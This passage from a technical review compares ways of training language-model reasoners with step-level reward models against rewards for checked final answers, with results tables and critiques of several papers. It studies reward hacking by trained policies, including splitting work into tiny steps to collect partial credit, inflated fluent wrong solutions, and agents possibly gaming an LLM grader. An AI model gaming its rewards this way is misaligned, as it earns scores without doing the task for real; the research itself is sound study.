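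The most serious limit comes from the labels. PRIME and *RL Tango* retrain the PRM on whether the final answer matches, so they need problems with known answers, and any error the answer check misses carries over into the PRM's training. Solution B to the pencil question, whose two errors cancel, counts as a success every time the policy writes it, and more rollouts like it only raise the PRM's scores for its steps. Adding step labels that also come from final answers doesn't help either. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further improvement from adding the *MATH-SHEPHERD* labels to an implicit PRM's training.

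## Combining step scores with checked final answers

Most systems that train on step scores also reward the final answer, because an answer check is much harder to exploit than a PRM. Rule-based checks are the default reward for mathematical reasoning, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

GRPO learns nothing from answer checks on a question where every rollout fails, but step scores can still rank the failed rollouts. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in every rollout on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and on 39.9% after one pass through them. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the shares were 82.9% and 78.2%.

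Methods for combining step scores with checked final answers differ greatly in how much the PRM affects the reward. A weighted average lets the PRM change the reward of every rollout, while filtering keeps its scores out of the reward entirely. Later designs use PRM scores in the reward again, but only under conditions that depend on the final answer.

### Weighted averages

The simplest combination averages a rollout's step scores and mixes the result with the answer reward:

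$$r = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, and $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zou and colleagues trained policies this way with ReasonFlux-PRM and found that $\lambda = 0.8$ worked best. At that weight, rollout A from the earlier example (step scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, wrong answer) gets a reward of 0.53, and rollout B (0.9 on every step, right answer) gets 0.92.

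A wrong solution can still outrank a right one if its average step score is higher by more than $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, which is 0.25 at this weight. For example, a fluent wrong solution that averages 0.95 gets a reward of 0.76, while a terse right one that averages 0.6 gets only 0.68. If step scores are between 0 and 1, a wrong solution can't outrank a right one when $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

Giving the PRM score a small weight $\lambda$ does not limit its influence when every rollout in a group is wrong. The answer term is then the same for all of them, and $\lambda$ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages at $\lambda = 0.01$ are the same as at $\lambda = 0.99$. On the hardest problems, the policy therefore learns only from the PRM's scores, and PRMs are least accurate on those problems. *VeriGate* reports that a strong PRM gives low scores to many correct solutions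 on DAPO-MATH.

Zou and colleagues found that the weighted average beat the answer check alone in most of their comparisons, but two other teams have since found the opposite. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested it on three policies, and Liu and colleagues tested it on three others. On all six, the weighted average did worse than GRPO with answers only, by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points. The largest loss was on a Llama model, whose writing differs from the Qwen solutions used to train the PRM. In the runs by Ye, Yu and colleagues, the policy's responses quickly lost variety and grew longer and more repetitive.

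Both teams took the PRM weight of 0.8 from Zou and colleagues, so their results are evidence against giving a PRM most of the weight, but weaker evidence about mixtures that give it less. PURE, which scores a solution by its worst step, beat training on the answer check alone when it combined step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

### Filtering the rollouts

Ye and colleagues propose using the PRM only to choose which rollouts to train on. Their method, PROF (process consistency filter), generates more rollouts than it needs, checks their answers to split them into a right group and a wrong group, and ranks the rollouts within each group by average step score. It keeps the rollouts with the highest averages from the right group. The method has two versions, which differ in how they choose from the wrong group. PROF-BOTH aims to keep the rollouts with the least support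 from the PRM, while PROF-POS picks at random.

The method also keeps the numbers of right and wrong rollouts as equal as possible, which maximises the variance of the rewards. If five of eight rollouts are right and the algorithm keeps four, it selects the two right ones with the best scores and two of the three wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO then gives the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, without using the step scores. The ranking penalises rollouts with only one step or very many, which discourages two of the tricks described earlier.

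A style that the PRM overrates can still spread under this scheme, but only through correct solutions, among which the filter prefers those written in that style. The drawback is that PROF doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails, because the rollouts left after filtering all have the same reward.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

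| Policy | Answers only | Weighted average | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-POS beat the answer check on all three policies. PROF-BOTH fell below it on the Llama model, where the PRM's scores are probably less reliable. Choosing the better version after seeing the results would make the method look better than it is. The two versions' scores also vary widely on small test sets. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 24.8% and 17.5% with the 7-billion-parameter model, while the answer check scored 20.6%.

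The choice of PRM mattered little. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM in place of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen one, the larger policy still reached 51.0% with PROF-POS and 50.5% with PROF-BOTH. Filtering takes extra computation because the policy generates rollouts that are then discarded, but the update takes less because it uses fewer rollouts. When Ye and colleagues generated 16 rollouts under both methods and used only 8 of them in PROF's update, PROF stayed ahead by almost 2% with equal estimated computation.

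In other tests, random filtering that kept the same balance of right and wrong rollouts was only slightly better than plain GRPO, so the step scores do contribute. Filtering only the wrong rollouts helped less than filtering only the right ones. Ranking all the rollouts in a single list worked worst and removed too many wrong ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions often contain several sound steps, which raises their average step score.

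The PRM is useful for filtering out bad reasoning, but it is far from precise. A Claude model judged that 26% of the right answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy rested on flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the right answers that the PRM ranked lower removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding a random half would have removed 50%. By the Claude model's judgments, about 18% of the remaining solutions are still flawed.

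### Step scores that depend on the outcome

A different approach puts the step scores back into the advantage but treats right and wrong rollouts differently. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call their version PROGRS. It gives each rollout a process score $S_i$, and subtracts from each wrong rollout's score the average over the wrong rollouts in its group:

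$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + \lambda \tilde S_i, \qquad \tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the maximum of a ratio in four positive numbers. The policy's solution sets all four equal and gets 3/4, using a tidy argument with plausible inequalities, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM gives this solution 0.736. The wrong rollouts for the question average 0.643, so the solution's bonus is only the difference, 0.093. In the two-rollout example, A is the only wrong rollout, so its centred score is 0.

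The process score starts as an average of step scores, with a deduction for inconsistency. The method cuts the solution into windows of three steps and lowers a window's score if the PRM's scores vary within it. With a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and leaving out a tiny constant, a window scores

$$\mu\,\big(0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-2\sigma/\mu}\big).$$

Rollout A forms a single window with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.26, and this spread lowers its score to about 0.45. Rollout B's scores are all equal, so its score stays at 0.9.

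Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PROGRS and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping limits, which they ran with rewards for final answers only. With eight rollouts per question, MATH-500 accuracy was 74.9% for PROGRS and 68.4% for DAPO. PROGRS's accuracy fell to 67.8% when they removed the centring and to 71.8% when they removed the deduction for inconsistency. On the 2025 AIME, DAPO scored 12.3% and PROGRS 10.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored higher on MATH-500, but on AMC 2023 it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for the stronger of two DAPO runs.

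That gain is well outside the reported spread over ten runs, which is about 0.8 points on MATH-500. But the paper describes these both as independent runs and as evaluation runs, so the spread may not include variation from retraining the policy.

The team argues that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise. That is wrong, and the error matters for interpreting the result. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all rollouts, but over the wrong ones alone

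$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{wrong}).$$

So an uncentred bonus on wrong rollouts tends to raise the probability of a wrong answer. Subtracting a constant from the wrong rollouts has the same expected effect as adding it to the right ones, so centring amounts to a larger reward for being right. This would explain why subtracting a single average from every rollout, which doesn't change the expected update, did much worse. In runs with four rollouts, it scored 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. Because of this equivalence, it is also unclear how much of the gain a larger answer reward could have achieved without centring.

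*VeriGate* restricts the PRM further, to questions on which every rollout fails. The experiments test two ways of using the scores, each with and without this gate. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, GRPO with rewards from final answers only averages 24.8% over six benchmarks.

| Use of step scores | On every question | Only when all rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores as one reward | 10.0% | 26.7% |
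| Forward sums for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

With the gate, even the product does better than checked final answers alone, although it ruined the policy when used everywhere. The choice of when to use the PRM seems to matter more than how the algorithm distributes its scores.

The paper reports gains over GRPO of about 20% for this policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Over two-thirds of the smaller policy's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no PRM, averages 26.6% in the same table.

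### Credit up to the first error

VPPO (Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization), the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses the PRM only to locate the first error in each failed rollout. Liu and colleagues chose this task because it has a definite correct answer and benchmarks already measure how well PRMs do it. The PRM never scores rollouts with correct answers.

The team first checked whether failed rollouts contain useful steps. In a sample of 3,000, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these correct steps made up 34% of the solution on average. They then tested a partly trained 4-billion-parameter policy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. On eight problems, all 32 attempts failed, but the policy reached the right answer when it restarted from the correct opening of one of its failures. The comparison favours restarting, because 32 continuations from each of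 up to 32 openings allow up to 1,024 tries, compared with 32 from scratch.

The algorithm marks the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Every token of a right rollout gets a value of 1. In a wrong rollout, tokens before the first error get a partial credit $\alpha$, normally 0.5, and the rest get 0. The advantage is a token's value minus the baseline, which is the average over rollouts of each rollout's mean token value:

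$$\hat A_{i,t} = v_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bar v_j, \qquad v_{i,t} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is right}\\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ precedes the first error}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the two-rollout example, A's third step is its first error, because 0.3 is below 0.8. If the steps are equally long, A's mean value is $0.5 \times 2/3 = 0.33$, B's is 1, and the baseline is 0.67. B's tokens get +0.33, A's first two steps get −0.17, and its third gets −0.67.

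The sound steps in A still have a negative advantage, though a smaller one than the bad step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the credited steps become more likely only if the baseline is below 0.5. If a third of each failed solution is sound, this requires fewer than about 40% of the rollouts to be correct. On easier questions, the partial credit only reduces the penalty on sound steps.

A variant of the method replaces any negative advantage before the first error with zero. A's advantages are then 0, 0 and −0.67, so the update leaves the correct steps alone. Liu and colleagues used the variant for a policy that had already been through instruction training, arguing that the early steps of its solutions are more often worth protecting. The variant lowered average accuracy by 0.7 and 0.8 points on two base models.

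VPPO can also learn from a group with no right answer. Suppose A is grouped with another failed rollout that is wrong from its first step. The baseline is then 0.17, A's first two steps get +0.33, and everything else gets −0.17. For an idealised problem with two choices at each of $H$ steps and one correct path, the VPPO paper proves that learning from answers alone takes at least about $2^H/H$ rollouts, while VPPO needs about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the PRM always identifies the correct opening.

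Real PRMs often misplace or miss the first error. The threshold of 0.8 came from tests on 1,700 wrong solutions in *ProcessBench*. At that setting, the Qwen PRM found the exact first error in 63.2% of them, placed it too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found none in 4.5%. Only a late placement gives credit to a faulty step. An early one withholds credit that GRPO wouldn't have given anyway. A wrong rollout in which the PRM finds no error gets no credit, so training doesn't reward a policy for producing wrong solutions whose errors the PRM misses entirely. On 294 of the policy's own rollouts, the PRM agreed with OpenAI's o1 model on the first error in 60.3% and placed it later than o1 did in 9.3%, so it was only slightly less reliable there.

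Sampling can locate a decisive mistake without a PRM. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) describes a method that looks for the first step from which a tool-using agent can no longer recover. On failed AIME runs, the method agreed with a separate recoverability test 66.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for a step chosen at random. Recoverability differs from correctness, since an agent can recover from an error. The method also needs extra rollouts, whereas the PRM raised the time per training step by only about a tenth.

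### VPPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 policies on MATH problems and tested them on eight benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Policy | Before training | Answers only | Weighted average | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking traces | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

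Part of VPPO's lead over GRPO on the base models comes from not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, rather than from the PRM. GRPO without that division scores 34.0% and 37.0%, which leaves VPPO ahead by 1.4 and 1.0 points.

Margins of that size may be due to chance. The averages include several competitions with only about 30 problems each, so even with 16 samples per problem, sampling alone gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of up to roughly 0.7 points. Each result also appears to come from one training run, so variation between random seeds has not been measured. On the 8-billion-parameter model, two-thirds of the lead over standard GRPO comes from HMMT 2025, a Harvard–MIT competition on which accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%, and the lead without that competition is half a point.

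Some indirect evidence suggests that the gain is small but real, rather than luck. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with ten different settings of VPPO, and eight of them beat the 34.0%. Results stayed between 35.3% and 35.4% with a partial credit of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and fell to 33.0% only at 0.9. On the 8-billion-parameter model, though, only two of four settings beat the corresponding GRPO run.

VPPO also raised pass@128, the chance of at least one right answer in 128 samples, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It rose from 49.9% to 53.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base (about two more problems out of 60), from 53.3% to 59.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base (about four more), and from 68.1% to 70.6% on the instruction-trained model (one or two more). A method that trains directly for pass@k did about as well at 128 samples, but it was less accurate with a single sample. Liu and colleagues' preferred explanation is that preserving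 the openings of failed attempts may keep alternative approaches available. On the instruction-trained model, however, VPPO was slightly behind GRPO at 8 and 16 samples.

### Step splitting

The policy learned to earn more partial credit without reasoning better, by splitting its work into shorter steps. The prompt told it to number its steps, and everything before the first faulty step earned credit. Suppose a faulty step is 100 tokens long and the mistake lies in the last 20. The step earns nothing as a whole, but if the policy splits it into five steps of 20 tokens, the first 80 tokens earn credit.

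The number of steps grew rapidly during training. In one published example, a policy took 26 numbered steps to solve an algebra question, including separate steps to restate the given functions and announce each substitution. With the remedy described next, the policy solved the same question in four.

The remedy is to give no credit to the last part of the correct opening. If the final 100 tokens before the error get no credit, splitting the faulty step in the example brings no extra credit. Liu and colleagues tried three rules for how many tokens to exclude: a fixed 200, a tenth of the response, and as many as the question contains. Average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base was 34.9%, 34.5% and 35.4% respectively, compared with 34.4% when no tokens were excluded. They adopted the third rule, and the results above use it.

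The rule is a stopgap, because the length of a question has no obvious connection to the length of a faulty step, and the cut also takes credit from genuine steps just before an error. Liu and colleagues say that it's unlikely to be the best choice everywhere and that step splitting needs a more principled solution. A policy could presumably still gain by splitting a step longer than the cut.

### Fading out the step scores

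The PRM's authority can also change over time. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B edits film trailers, and the reward combines an outcome score with a score for each turn:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the score of turn $t$ in rollout $i$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation at the same turn across the group. A Gemini model judges each turn as −1, 0 or +1, and the algorithm averages three such judgements. A different Gemini model helps to grade the finished work.

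In three of the four tasks, the agent selects shots, puts them in order, or trims them. In the fourth and longest, Fine Cut, it arranges dialogue, music and transitions over a fixed sequence of pictures, which takes more than 60 turns on average.

The researchers trained for 50 updates in three ways: with the outcome reward alone, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, and with $\lambda$ decreasing from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. The fixed weight led to the reward hacking described earlier, and the outcome reward fell after update 30. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from 81 tasks based on films outside the training set. The last column shows the share of attempts that ran out of turns or other resources.

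| Training | Three shorter tasks, average | Fine Cut | All 81 tasks | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Faded process weight | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

Some habits from the early phase persisted after the reward for them had faded. The agent trained with a fading weight on step scores looked at 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only agent, and wrote longer reasoning. It also usually completed the task.

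On the three shorter tasks, which comprise 55 validation tasks, the difference between 0.568 and 0.559 is too small to mean anything. A score 0.4 higher on just one of the 15 ordering tasks would account for it. Nearly nine-tenths of the overall advantage comes from Fine Cut, where the gap is 0.092. This is plausibly because an outcome reward gives harmful and helpful turns the same credit, and Fine Cut had more harmful turns to begin with. Before training, the process judge rated 36% of its turns harmful and few helpful, compared with 9% to 12% harmful in the other tasks.

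Even the Fine Cut result comes from 26 validation tasks and one training run per method. The researchers repeated every evaluation four times, which reduces sampling noise but not training noise. They also chose when to fade the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. The faded run continues from that run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two share their first 20 updates and the comparison between them is fairly clean. The outcome-only run was trained separately, so chance differences in training could explain more of the gap between it and the faded run.

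Fine Cut's outcome reward is a language model's grade of the finished edit, not a checked answer. The same model supplied both the training reward and the final grades. All three trained agents could therefore have learned to get higher grades without making better edits, and an agent that spends more turns on each edit might have had more ways to do so.

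## Whether step-level training beats training on final answers alone

Once the step scores fade to zero, the model is training on final answers alone, which needs no PRM. This simpler method has produced some of the strongest reasoning models whose training is public, so step scores are worth using only if their benefits outweigh the extra resources they require.

### The case for final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for leaving PRMs out of its reasoning training. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the training system. The paper still describes PRMs as useful for reranking solutions and guiding a search, but concludes that the benefit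 is too small to justify the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek raised its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to over 70% by training on rule-based rewards. The Chinese company Moonshot also reported training its Kimi k1.5 model without PRMs. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) traces the approach back to OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI's announcement described o1's training only as large-scale reinforcement learning and didn't disclose the rewards.

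DeepSeek's developers described their experience with a PRM but gave no accuracy figures for a run that used one, so their report is not a measured comparison. Their model was also strong before training. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each AIME problem, only about 7% of 16-rollout groups would contain no right answer. Many PRM experiments use much weaker models, which produce such groups far more often.

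Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a broader negative result in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on synthetic algebra and logic problems. Half of the problems lacked a valid derivation, and the correct answer to such algebra problems was "Unknown". GRPO with outcome rewards led all three models to answer "Unknown" to every algebra problem, so they scored 100% on the unanswerable half and 0% on the rest.

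Step scores did not work on any model or dataset the team tried, although they should help because they can credit the sound part of a failed derivation. The team split solutions into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit tags. They tried scores from a judging model, from rules that matched intermediate values, and from the entropy of the policy's predictions, both alone and combined with the outcome reward. Even the plausible designs suited only one of the two tasks.

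Adding one correct reference solution to each group of five rollouts helped, because every group then contained a success. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% on the algebra problems, and the other two reached 60.6% and 65.7%. The paper covers the failed step rewards in a short appendix without accuracy figures, and none of those it lists came from a PRM trained on step labels. The paper is therefore better evidence against improvised step rewards than against trained PRMs.

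### Faster learning

The main evidence for step scores is that they speed up training. PURE, PRIME and progress rewards all matched outcome-only training in less than half as many training steps or samples. Many of these comparisons stop after a few hundred updates, so a lead at the end could mean that step scores raise the performance a model can eventually reach, or only that they help it learn faster.

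Step-level training is faster partly because step scores still provide a signal when every rollout in a group fails, while final-answer rewards do not. Such groups are common at the start of agent training. In the first iteration of the runs in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), all eight rollouts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

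VPPO's theorem shows how large this benefit can be in an ideal case. When each of $H$ steps offers two choices and only one path is correct, step-level training needs about $H$ rollouts, compared with at least about $2^H/H$ for training on final answers alone. With 20 steps, a policy that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until then the answer check returns only zeros.

With a perfect detector of first errors, training can learn from every failed attempt. If each step has two choices and the first error is at step 3, then steps 1 and 2 were right, and so is the other choice at step 3. Training can therefore find the correct path one step at a time. If the detector makes random mistakes, they average out over many rollouts, but a PRM that consistently rejects one correct step can steer the policy off the only path to the answer.

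### When outcomes contain enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if the data cover the situations that good solutions pass through, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

A simple case shows how a learner can identify the correct steps from the total score alone. Suppose a solution consists of ten independent choices between two options, each worth one point if correct and nothing otherwise. A random solution gets all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average, but the learner doesn't need a perfect solution. For each choice, it can compare the average total of the solutions that took one option with the average of those that took the other. The remaining nine choices add noise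 that averages out, so a few hundred solutions are enough to identify the correct option for all ten.

The two theorems are consistent because random guessing in VPPO's problem doesn't meet the coverage condition. In a fixed collection of random 20-step solutions, only about one in 524,000 gets the first 19 steps right, so step labels on that collection would give almost no information about the last step either. VPPO needs so few rollouts because it keeps sampling from an improving policy, which gets further along the correct path each time.

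Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from the algorithms and not from missing information in the outcomes. But a polynomial factor can still mean needing much more data. For a fifty-step episode, a factor equal to the number of steps would mean fifty times as much.

They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This works because the terms cancel as described earlier for progress scores, leaving only the final reward minus a starting chance of success that the policy can't change.

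### Planning with two algorithms

The learning algorithm can determine whether a step reward is needed. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat planning as finding a path through a graph. They prove results for policy gradients and Q-learning, and test them on a one-layer transformer with a 100-node graph.

If the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, and there is no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss is identical to the loss for imitating the correct paths that the policy has just sampled. The policy can still do better than one trained to imitate a fixed dataset, because sampling finds correct paths that the dataset lacks. But its outputs become less varied throughout training, even after it solves every training problem. A KL penalty preserves variety but sometimes lowers accuracy.

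Q-learning trains the model to predict the best total reward available after each move. For target $g$, current node $u$ and next node $v$, the prediction moves toward

$$r + \max_w Q(g,v,w),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $w$ runs over the possible moves from $v$. With only an outcome reward, $r$ is zero until the path reaches the target. An illegal jump to a node near the target then looks as good as a legal move there, because the formula considers only what can happen next. The paper's process reward gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each illegal move, which removes this bias. Q-learning can then reach full training accuracy without losing variety, and it can also learn from another policy's rollouts.

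This is a clear theoretical benefit of step rewards, but it applies to an algorithm that developers rarely use for language models, and the rewards come from exact knowledge of the graph. The policy-gradient analysis covers only outcome rewards, so it doesn't show whether step scores would improve PPO or GRPO.

### Step values from fresh rollouts

If outcomes contain enough information, an algorithm can extract step-level credit from the answer check without a learned reward model. VinePPO does this by sampling new continuations from points within each rollout, as *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) summarises. The estimated value $\hat V(s_t)$ of a state is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer, as in a soft Monte Carlo label, and a step's advantage is the change in that value:

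$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

For the last step, the rollout's own outcome takes the place of $\hat V(s_{t+1})$.

VinePPO makes new value estimates for every batch and uses them directly, so the policy has no PRM to exploit. The estimates are noisy. With nine continuations per state and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24, which is larger than the change in success rate from most single steps. This noise averages out over many rollouts, unlike a PRM's errors, which are the same each time it scores the same text.

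The drawback is the amount of sampling. A six-step solution has five intermediate states, so sampling nine continuations from each gives 45. If continuations average half the length of a full solution, they add the equivalent of about 22 solutions to every rollout. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who developed VinePPO, nevertheless reported that it overtook ordinary PPO with up to 9 times fewer updates and up to 3 times less wall-clock time, on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO was still far slower than PRIME in the comparison described earlier.

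### Progress against a reference solution

A worked solution can provide step-level credit with much less sampling. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, have a language model extract the main intermediate results from a reference solution. A judging model then counts how many of these results the policy has reached. If $\phi(s)$ is the count in state $s$, the reward for the next segment of the solution is

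$$r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

Repeating an earlier result doesn't raise the count, so filler earns no credit. A correct solution might skip most of the reference results, and a plain count would then rank it below a failed solution that follows the reference. The method therefore treats a result as reached once the policy has reached everything that depends on it, so reaching the final answer earns credit for all the results.

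The reference results for the pencil question are 48, 39 and 13. Solution A reaches the first two and gets 2 out of 3. Solution B, whose errors cancel, gets no credit for writing 46, but its next line states 39. If the judge matches only the values, that line earns credit for both 39 and 48, and the final answer, 13, earns the third point. B then gets full marks, as it would if only the final answer were checked.

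Fu and colleagues prove that their reward and the answer check have the same optimal policies, provided some policy can always reach the answer. When the policy can't reach the answer, for instance because of a tight token limit, their reward is highest for getting as far as possible towards it.

They also compare how clearly different rewards indicate the direction of improvement. The signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate is its average divided by its standard deviation, and the number of rollouts needed for a given precision is proportional to the inverse square of that ratio. Suppose a problem has $n$ parts and the policy solves each with probability $p$.

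| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must be right | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{-n}$ |
| Share of parts reached, one score per rollout | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n$ |
| Credit for each turn, parts in sequence | constant | constant |
| Credit for each turn, independent parts | $n^{1/2}$ | $1/n$ |

At $p = 0.8$, going from 8 parts to 24 multiplies the data needed by about 36 with the all-or-nothing reward, by 3 with a single partial score, and by at most a constant factor with credit for each turn. Experiments on arithmetic puzzles and matrix operations showed the same pattern, and the gap widened as the tasks grew longer.

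The next experiment used GSM-Infinite, a generator of synthetic word problems with adjustable length. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and each run used 400 million training tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged four segments per rollout. The table gives success rates.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
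| Judged correctness of segments | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Reference matching, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Reference matching, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At every problem length, rewarding logical correctness did worse than checking the final answer, which is further evidence against simple step rewards. But this reward is a weak version of a PRM, because the judge read each segment without the ones before it. Matching by segment did slightly worse than the answer check on short problems and much better on longer ones.

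Some of that gain depends on other settings. On the longest problems, the method's score fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without an added outcome reward, and to 7.1% when the algorithm divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. Fu and colleagues don't appear to report an outcome-only run without that division, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the step-level reward.

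Results on ordinary mathematics problems were less consistent. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, reference matching scored higher than GRPO on HMMT 2025 (37.9% vs. 35.4%) but lower on the 2025 AIME (53.5% vs. 56.0%). Both test sets are too small for either difference to mean much.

The method was more useful on 382 problems that a 4-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO left accuracy at 0.4%. Training with reference matching at a limit of about 4,000 tokens raised accuracy to 3.5% when the model was tested with a limit of about 16,000, and pass@8 rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. The best alternative, which starts some rollouts partway through a reference solution, reached 1.2% accuracy and 6.3% pass@8. The test appears to use the training problems with a longer token limit, so it is weak evidence about performance on new problems.

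GRPO gets no training signal on these problems, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The new method also had solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, while GRPO had only the answers. The experiments ran for 12 to 24 hours on 32 of Google's AI chips, and the outcome-only runs took longer because they sampled so many failed groups.

### Agents with long episodes

Tool-using agents may take dozens of actions before they receive a reward. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two benchmarks with this kind of delayed reward. ALFWorld is a text-based world with household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find a specified product, choose the right options and buy it.

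Their method, DM-PRM, uses an existing commercial model, Jev 1.13, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The question is whether a given step made progress toward completing the task. The advantage of step $k$ in rollout $i$ is then

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of "yes", $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group, and $w$ is a weight. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so the bonus doesn't grow with the number of steps that follow.

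The table gives success rates after 150 iterations. GiGPO and GraphGPO don't use a reward model. GiGPO compares the outcomes of different actions taken from the same state in its rollouts, and GraphGPO extends this idea to a graph of visited states.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
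| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

Adding step scores to GRPO raised its success rate by 23.7 points in familiar rooms, but GiGPO beat GRPO by 20.0 points using outcomes alone. In new rooms the gains over GRPO were 29.2 points with step scores and 22.9 with GiGPO, and on WebShop they were 13.1 and 7.0. Much of the gain can therefore come from distributing the outcome reward among steps more carefully, as Jia and colleagues would predict. Step scores still improved the stronger methods.

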